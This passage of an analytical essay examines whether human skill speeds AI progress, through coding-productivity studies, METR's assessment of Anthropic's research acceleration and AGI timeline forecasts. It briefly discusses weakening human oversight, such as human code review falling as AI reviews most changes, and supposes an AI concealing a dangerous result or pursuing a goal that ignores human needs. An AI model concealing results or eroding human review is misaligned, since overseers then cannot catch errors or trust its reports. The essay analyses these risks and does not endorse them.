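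The two readings are compatible, because experts can absorb any one result quickly and still fall behind if results arrive faster, as can happen to software teams reviewing AI-written code. Research can speed up even while the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 20 hypotheses a year and test all of them, and with AI it thinks of 40 and tests 30. It now tests 50% more hypotheses than before, but its backlog grows by ten a year.

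The famous cases make it seem that people absorb AI results faster than they usually do. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines and refuted a conjecture that many mathematicians had tried to prove, so dozens of them put aside other work to study it. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, is 166 pages long, and in mid-September Aaronson thought that probably nobody had read and understood it. A fairer test would be to pick 30 of the 372 results at random and check a year later how many of them someone outside OpenAI could explain at a blackboard.

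Slow human absorption holds back the use of discoveries only where people are the ones using them. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers would find new uses for them, some of them practical, but he notes that people could also leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Gao's paper is already a partial example of this. In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra argue that people would want to understand anyway. They say that even if a machine in 1965 could have determined whether any given problem has a fast algorithm, theorists would still have asked why some problems have one and others don't, and the answers would still have been among the best work in the field. They propose that leading conferences accept short papers judged only on their concepts, with a Lean file in place of the written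 proofs. They concede that later AI models may become good at concepts too.

There is less evidence for the prediction that fewer people will train. Professors' worries don't show how many students will leave, and some would have left anyway because academic jobs are scarce. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Pavel Etingof (2026) advises young mathematicians to use AI "to know more mathematics", which assumes that they will want to. Aaronson is less sure, and asks how the field can persuade people to go through years of intense training if their role will be to check and explain arguments that AI companies hand them. Understanding the Unique Games proof took several people who had already spent much of their careers on that kind of problem. If fewer students start now, the shortage of such people will be worst in ten or twenty years.

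## Measurements of AI development: whether skilled people speed up progress

In AI research, unlike mathematics, people and AI together produce better AI. Researchers build a model that helps them write code and run experiments, so they build the next model sooner. The next model is a more capable assistant, so each round of development could take less time than the last. The rounds could shorten further if the researchers also become more skilled.

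A researcher may be getting twice as much done as a year ago because they have a better AI model, or because of human learning, such as getting better at choosing experiments, spotting mistakes and deciding what to delegate.

To separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models, an experiment would have to give the same model to people with different amounts of practice, and old and new models to people with equal practice. No large study has done this with AI researchers. Most studies compare working with AI to working without it, so they measure how useful the tool is to the participants, whatever their skill.

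### The proposal for co-improvement

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, argued for co-improvement in December 2025. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, and to stop aiming for AI that improves itself unaided.

People and AI would first study the failures of current models together and agree on a problem. They would design a benchmark for it, propose new methods and training data, plan the experiments, and write and run the code. Then they would look for the causes of any errors, with AI examining far more cases than people could read. They would use what they found to help them choose the next problem. They would also collaborate on safety methods, computing systems and writing up results.

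The argument that this would be faster draws on the history of AI. Several major advances combined new data with a new method. For example, the image-recognition network AlexNet depended on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Each advance took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends, so anything that makes them better at research should bring the next one sooner. Weston and Foerster also note that models became good at coding after developers deliberately trained them for it, and they expect the same to work for research collaboration.

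They think co-improvement would be safer because people could steer the work at every step. An AI told to "solve AI" on its own might pursue a version of that goal that ignored human needs.

This is a good argument that better researchers would speed up AI research. It doesn't establish that people and AI together would be faster than AI alone, which depends on how well AI can do research without people. Weston and Foerster say it can't yet do so well enough. They accept that in the long run AI will surpass people at everything "by a large margin", and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. So their claim about speed holds only until AI can do research well enough on its own.

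Competition might end the collaboration sooner. If human checking slows the work, a company that drops it will get ahead of one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same worry about having people approve every AI decision. Weston and Foerster acknowledge that leading companies are already pursuing self-improving AI despite knowing the risks, and mainly urge AI researchers to choose differently. A stronger reply is that competition also rewards companies for keeping people who catch expensive mistakes or choose better experiments. But companies lose that reason once AI does those things as well as people do, and a company in a hurry may decide too early that AI has reached that point.

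### Experienced programmers in 2025

Coding is the easiest part of AI research to measure, although most of the evidence comes from ordinary software developers. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

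The programmers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown no longer applies. The misjudgement still matters because some evidence about AI research comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR repeated the trial later in 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The returning programmers had both better tools and more practice, so it is unclear which of these helped.

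### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting them. The average active developer made 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 a month by April 2026.

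To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, adjusting for changes among the developer's colleagues in the same months. By their main estimate, AI raised output by about 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and by roughly a further 31% as use accumulated. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused that too, for example through better models that everyone used, so its total effect could be between about 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

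A gain that grows with use looks like human learning. AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three major model releases, which seems to be evidence against better tools as the explanation. But the comparison is imprecise, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. It also can't detect an improvement that reached both groups.

Developers were also using far more AI. Average spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. When He and colleagues lined up the developers by the month they started, the average gain was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine, whereas learning would suggest a steady rise. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but the most productive people may have chosen to use more AI.

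Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found more evidence of an effect from better tools. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code as the developer types. It was up 140% once developers added agents that write code alongside them, and 180% with agents that work alone. The gains also coincided with major model launches.

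The two studies may not conflict, because the method He and colleagues used removes any benefit that reached the whole company in the same month.

Existing skill may also affect how much people gain from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. But a study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Even if experience helps, most of the experienced programmers in the *Science* study gained theirs before they had AI, so the result doesn't show that AI is producing more experts.

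### Why human review limits the gain

The gains that Demirer and colleagues found shrink as code gets closer to becoming finished software.

| Measure of a developer's output | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
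| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers attribute this to the human work still needed to review, test and release the software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human effort, while at a very high value either could replace the other.

In a simple version of the model where code and human effort start out equally important, doubling the code that reaches a stage raises that stage's output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the people at that stage also became twice as effective, unlimited code would raise output to about 2.5 times its original level. Learning to review AI's work better could therefore raise output much more than generating more of it.

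However, the elasticity is inferred from the pattern in the table, and people may not be the only bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had risen across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps had not. Some of the extra software may have been poor, or users may not have found it yet.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. But that measure would miss slower damage, such as a growing amount of code that nobody understands.

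The company thus got round the bottleneck mainly by asking less of people, as the competition argument predicts. Something similar may be happening in AI developers' own public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. But for accounts the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

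Companies could also ease the bottleneck by changing how people work. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests using smaller teams and moving staff to the later stages. Demirer thinks AI can take over many of the steps that delay work, except those that depend on technical or institutional knowledge. People's knowledge would matter longest in those steps.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

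From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated at Anthropic whether AI itself is improving faster, which studies of ordinary programmers can't show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

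The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

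The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

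According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

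Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

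*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic published a document saying AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less cautious, giving an estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

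Earlier in the year, Anthropic had credited people with a major advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the big jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the researchers involved, who had worked with older and weaker models. This is unusually direct evidence that skilled people can speed up AI progress, though the company kept the details secret. Nothing in this account suggests that the researchers had become more skilled by learning from AI.

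### How much faster the researchers are working

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. AI progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms, and researchers work mainly on the algorithms.

Suppose training runs and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double total progress to four units while training runs still contribute one, algorithms must contribute three, triple what they did before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work.

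Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day, which is much more useful than nine extra colleagues.

The estimate is very sensitive to METR's figure. If Anthropic had accelerated by 1.4 times instead of two, the same first steps would give just over three times as much work instead of nine.

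Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. These reports are only weak evidence, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial could not tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. METR (May 2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

A tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with much more than coding. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double output. By the same reasoning, a tenfold speed-up requires that no more than a tenth of the original work still goes at its old pace. Either AI is already helping with most parts of research at Anthropic, or the true speed-up is less than tenfold.

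None of these calculations separates the effect of better models from that of more skilled researchers. People at Anthropic have probably learned a lot about working with AI, and METR's figure would include any benefit from that. Nobody has measured how much slower the company would be if its researchers had today's models but only last year's experience of using them.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

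Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Six weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the quality of Google's recent models, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). He said it also helped the company release four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. He said people would continue to oversee the process, and did not claim that it ran without them.

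Both accounts could be right. AI might have let Google maintain its old rate of progress, but not exceed it, as new ideas became harder to find. Google could also have released versions more quickly without improving its best model more quickly, or AI's contribution may have grown during the autumn. But a company may want to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in a newspaper interview, and no outside group has examined Google as METR examined Anthropic.

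The contrast with Anthropic could come from real differences between the companies or from different ways of measuring. A shared test would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Owen (2026) reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the early answer, based on a test called InnovationEval, is "No". Anthropic could still have seen a large speed-up, because AI can make researchers much faster without replacing them.

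### Human knowledge as training data

People also affect AI progress by writing text that developers use to train models. Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, was a useful source because other users corrected and voted on the answers. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs found in 2024 that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared it with Russian and Chinese sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

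Someone who asks a chatbot instead of posting on a public site may get a good answer sooner, but nobody else can read the answer or correct it. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to learn from the conversation, but its competitors and the public can't. So when a public site shrinks, some AI developers may still get as much knowledge as before.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have modelled how accurate AI advice could lead to "knowledge collapse". In their 2026 model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make the effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to general knowledge. AI that gives accurate personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile, so people contribute less. Above some level of accuracy, general knowledge can eventually disappear,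 even though each person still gets good advice. Better ways of sharing what people learn make this less likely.

Andrew Peterson (2024) modelled a different cause. AI tends to give common views and leave out rare ones, so people who rely on it because it is cheap may end up with a narrower and less accurate picture of the world. Professional Go players have similarly converged on the engine's corner patterns, but their play improved as they did.

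These models describe how general knowledge could collapse, but nobody has shown that it is shrinking. Acemoglu and his colleagues' result depends on people cutting back sharply on learning when AI gives good advice. A few enthusiasts may also write most of the useful public answers, in which case it matters more whether they continue than whether everyone else stops asking.

AI developers also get data by paying doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write problems, demonstrate solutions and grade a model's answers. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day in total. An expert who has learned something new can pass it on to a model this way without publishing it. But the supply of this data depends on people continuing to become experts, so widespread deskilling would eventually reduce it.

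Models can also produce their own training data. Weston and Foerster describe synthetic data and AI judges as standard methods for leading models. Like self-play, these methods work best where a computer can check the result. Otherwise, a model may reward its own mistakes. Human knowledge is therefore likely to remain valuable longest in fields such as medicine and management, where checking an answer can take years.

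### When human learning would change the pace

Better human skill speeds up AI progress most when AI has already accelerated the rest of the work. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher ten days, with six for coding and four for choosing the idea and interpreting the result. If the researcher learns to do the four days' work in three, the experiment takes nine days, which is 11% faster. Once AI has cut the coding to half a day, the same learning reduces the total from 4.5 days to 3.5, which is 29% faster.

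If AI also learned to choose ideas and interpret results as well as the researcher, and did both in half a day, the experiment could take one day. It would take three and a half days if the researcher still did those steps. Keeping the researcher involved might still be right, because a person might notice a dangerous result that the AI ignored or concealed. But the benefit would be safety rather than speed, and the company would need a reason to keep the researcher involved when its competitors did not.

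Human skill would make little difference to the pace of AI development if AI could do the whole job better and people no longer took part. It might also make little difference before then, if progress depended mostly on computing power. A researcher who works twice as fast gains almost nothing when every experiment has to wait a month for chips. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help more than speed, because fewer of those months would be wasted.

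## Forecasts: how human learning enters estimates of when AGI arrives

A forecast of when AGI will arrive needs an estimate of how fast AI is improving and a standard for AI to reach. Whether human learning can change that standard depends on which people AI has to match.

### Three bars

A forecaster can compare AI with people as they were on a fixed date, such as the end of 2025, so that later human learning doesn't change the standard. If the comparison is instead with the best people at the time, working without AI, the standard rises if they learn from AI and falls if they lose skill by relying on it.

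The aided bar is the performance of the best people using AI. They can always accept the AI's answer, so if they judge well when to do so, the AI alone can match but never outperform them. Comparing AI with this bar therefore tests whether a person still adds anything.

The numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose AI is 300 points behind the best unaided people and gains 100 points a year. Then

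years until AI reaches the bar = starting gap / (AI's yearly gain − the bar's yearly rise)

| Bar | Starting gap | Yearly change in the bar | Years until AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as they were at the start | 300 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Best unaided people, if they learn from AI | 300 | +10 | 3.3 |
| Best unaided people, if they lose skill | 300 | −10 | 2.7 |
| Best people using AI | 400 | +20 | 5.0 |

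Learning delays the crossing by four months, while deskilling brings it forward by about three, although the AI is the same in both cases. People using AI start higher because the AI helps them, but they improve by only 20 points a year because they add less to its work as the AI improves. If their contribution stopped shrinking, they would gain 100 points a year and the AI alone would never catch them.

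Human learning affects the forecast more when AI improves slowly. If AI gained only 20 points a year while the human bar rose by 10 points a year, the wait would double from 15 years to 30.

AGI has to match people at nearly everything, so its arrival depends on the tasks where AI is still worse than experts. Experts probably have less to learn from AI at those tasks, so the bar set by unaided human performance may rise slowly there. Professional Go players, for example, improved only after programs had overtaken them, too late for better human play to delay that. AI might still help experts improve at tasks it does badly, for instance by finding relevant research or giving them more time to practise.

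### Which people the definitions refer to

Most definitions of AGI don't fully specify the human standard an AI must meet. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, who presumably works without AI but could be an adult of 2025 or of the year of the test. The percentiles in *Defining AI Agents* depend on how skilled the population is, so if skilled adults all improved, an AI could fall from "expert" to "competent" without getting any worse.

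*AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) quotes the 2023 survey of AI researchers as asking about "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task". "Unaided" describes the machines, and the phrase doesn't specify whether the humans may use AI.

Companies' predictions can be even vaguer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precise enough to be proved wrong, and calls it unlikely to come true.

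*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) uses AGI to mean a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition could refer to future experts, but the AI Futures Project's model uses a fixed bar. An AI qualifies if, "dropped into the present day" with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Jobs invented later don't count, so this target can't keep moving away in the way Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

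The forecasters also noticed that training can change the human performance against which AI is measured. They define superintelligence partly by comparison with the median professional, but professions differ in size and competence, so they imagine that everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance test, had trained professionally for the task, and use that group's median.

If an AI milestone is loosely defined, deskilling can make it arrive sooner. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the engineers had forgotten how to work without AI, the company would make that choice sooner. The model's formal definition avoids this problem by referring to the present day. Meeting either definition would not show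 that engineers no longer add anything, because a company might prefer AI alone to engineers alone and still do best with both.

### Human baselines in tests

A human baseline is the human performance that evaluators compare AI against. METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project has used in its forecasts, is based on how long skilled people take to complete software tasks. An AI with an 80% time horizon of four hours succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take these people four hours.

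If people became twice as fast, tasks that now take them four hours would take two, and the AI's horizon would halve. Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026 that the horizon was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would return to its earlier length in four months.

The people in METR's baseline also differ in skill. As Kokotajlo understands it, more skilled people tended to do the longer tasks. They presumably finished sooner than the people who did the short tasks would have, which makes the long tasks look shorter than they should and AI's progress look slower. He guesses that this doesn't make a huge difference.

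Other recent tests use different bars. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI with the superforecasters of 2024, a fixed bar. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments used debaters as an unaided bar, which coaching did not clearly raise. Metaculus's professional forecasters of summer 2026 could be an unaided or an aided bar, depending on how much AI they used.

Evaluators have a practical reason to move towards fixed human baselines, because new ones cost money and the cost rises exponentially as tasks get longer. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027. A fixed baseline, however, cannot show whether people have improved since it was measured.

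Evaluators who want a baseline for human performance without AI also have to keep participants from using it, which proved difficult in Shen and Tamkin's pilot study. Kokotajlo hopes benchmark providers will start to report how skilled their human participants were and how long they took. It would be just as useful to know whether participants could use AI and how much practice they had with it.

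### How the AI Futures Model represents researchers

The AI Futures Model divides research skill into coding and research taste. Taste means choosing good directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Coding and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

According to a reader's summary in the discussion of *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update*, the median researcher in the model has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. As AI improves, it replaces the researchers it is better than, and the company's taste is the average of those that remain. This average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once the whole company relies on AI's taste.

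In the model, the number of human researchers can grow, and they get more done when AI takes over some of the coding. But the spread of research taste among them is fixed, and the model has no term for people becoming more skilled. The modellers acknowledge that it also omits any benefit from combining human and AI taste.

This omission probably makes little difference if AI's taste improves as fast as they assume, by about three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace of progress. Suppose learning from AI improved the top researchers' taste by half a standard deviation, which in the model means choosing experiments about 23% more valuable. If AI then had to match their improved taste, it would need only two more months at that pace.

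Since the model's bar is fixed, better researchers could only bring its forecast forward. If everyone's taste improved by 10% tomorrow and progress depended on nothing else, a milestone a year away would arrive about a month sooner. The real effect would be smaller, because progress also depends on computing power for training, and AI would do more of the research as the year went on.

### The November 2026 update

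The AI Futures Project's main milestone is now the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research at least as well as a company staffed by the world's best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

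In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a SAR was 2031. By August 2026, he gave even odds of one before 2029, which was sooner than any of his colleagues expected. This revision is much larger than the few months by which human learning might plausibly move the date.

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. The forecasters calculated that it implied AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%. They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

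| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the outcomes that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in researchers' self-reported gains from AI | Mid-2028 |

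The February date is uncertain. The model predicted a later date when the forecasters also required it to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably not ones that would undermine the main conclusions.

The last method may include the effect of human learning without separating it out, because researchers who get better at using AI will report larger gains even if the AI stays the same. The August update used a similar method for coding. It subtracted one from the factor by which AI speeds up engineers and extrapolated the growth of the result.

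Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI in January and twice as fast in July, so their speed gain doubles from 50% to 100% in six months. If practice alone would have raised the gain to 75%, better AI multiplied it by only 1.33. At that rate, the next doubling would take about 14 months if practice stopped helping. A forecaster who expected it in six months would predict full automation too early, because engineers' practice doesn't make an AI able to work without them.

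### Other forecasts

METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses a model with eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Under deliberately conservative assumptions, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. The note was published nine months before METR's report on Anthropic, so it does not include that evidence. With six or seven years to go, a lasting 10% increase in the pace of research would bring the milestone forward by roughly seven months, compared with about one month in the AI Futures forecast.

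ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, adapts the November model by splitting research taste in two. One part is choosing small experiments whose results also hold at large scale. AI can learn this fairly easily because researchers can run the large version and see. The other part, which ronbodkin calls validity, is knowing whether a better test score means a better model. It is much harder to check, so he assumes that AI's judgement of validity improves by only half a standard deviation for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, instead of three.

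This one change moves TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029. The post also models how human researchers divide their time between writing code, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents. None of these terms represents researchers getting better at the work, and including that could have a substantial effect. If people's sense of validity improved by half a standard deviation, AI would need a year of progress at the 2025 pace to match the improvement, compared with two months under the AI Futures Project's assumption.

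Some forecasts estimate how much computing it would take to match a human brain, which avoids having to choose a group of people to compare AI with. Cotra's 2020 report did this and gave a median of 2050. Learning doesn't make people's brains bigger, so it can't raise this requirement. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch, also bases its requirement for AGI on the brain, and with its median settings it predicts AGI in 2034. Users can change how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other, which affects how long people remain a bottleneck, but none of the settings its developers highlight controls growth in human skill.

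Other writers accept METR's evidence but doubt the 2027 dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he expects one to lead quickly to TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People with longer timelines often argue that going from a SAR to TED-AI requires data from other fields, which AI research can't supply. He finds this argument plausible but is undecided.

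| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | TED-AI | Unlikely in 2027 |
| ronbodkin, November 2026 | TED-AI | February 2029 |
| METR, February 2026 | Over 99% of AI research automated | Late 2032 |

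If Tadepalli's sceptics are right, human learning could matter for longer outside AI research. Doctors and managers, for example, would have more years to learn from AI before it matched them.

### Why people disagree about the effect of human learning

Narayanan and Kapoor count tools as part of human ability, which makes AGI a less meaningful threshold. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that better AI can improve both sides of a comparison between people and machines. They also think people may not know when AGI has arrived, even afterwards. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) took self-improving AI seriously but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI.

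Others think people improve too slowly to affect when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this about enhancing human brains, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison of AI and human research effort suggests the same. Lifland and colleagues forecast as if this were true, without arguing for it.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor debated whether human genius is near a limit. One thought that a larger population produces better geniuses because it contains more unusual people. Another replied that Aristotle and Einstein seem roughly comparable, despite enormous population growth between them. On either view, the best people improve slowly. Both views concern natural talent, though, and training can work much faster. For example, professional Go players cut their losses in the opening by nearly half in under three years.

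Weston and Foerster think that people and AI working together will bring advanced AI sooner. This could be true even if the bar rises. In the illustration, if human learning raises the unaided bar by 10 points a year and also increases AI's yearly gain from 100 to 110, the two effects cancel and AI still takes three years to reach the bar. If AI's gain rises to 120, it takes 2.7 years.

The best experts in every field set the unaided bar, while a few thousand AI researchers have most of the influence on the speed of AI research. Those researchers could make AGI arrive sooner by learning a great deal from AI, even if most other experts learned very little.

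Those who think human learning is too slow disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether a person's AI tools count as part of that person's ability. Changing the definition of ability wouldn't settle whether people will keep adding something to what AI does alone. That is a factual question, which can be tested using the aided bar, by comparing AI alone with people who use AI.

Weston and Foerster's disagreement with those who think human learning is too slow is about how long AI research will continue to need people. If a SAR arrives in 2027, researchers will have about a year in which their skill can make a difference. If METR's 2032 date is closer to correct, they will have time to learn much more, and each improvement will have longer to add up.

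Narayanan and Kapoor share Weston and Foerster's hope that people and AI will work together. But Weston and Foerster focus on obstacles in laboratory research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles are the time people need to learn to use AI and the time organisations need to change how they work. If they are right, people who learn faster will feel the effects of AI sooner, whether or not AGI arrives earlier.
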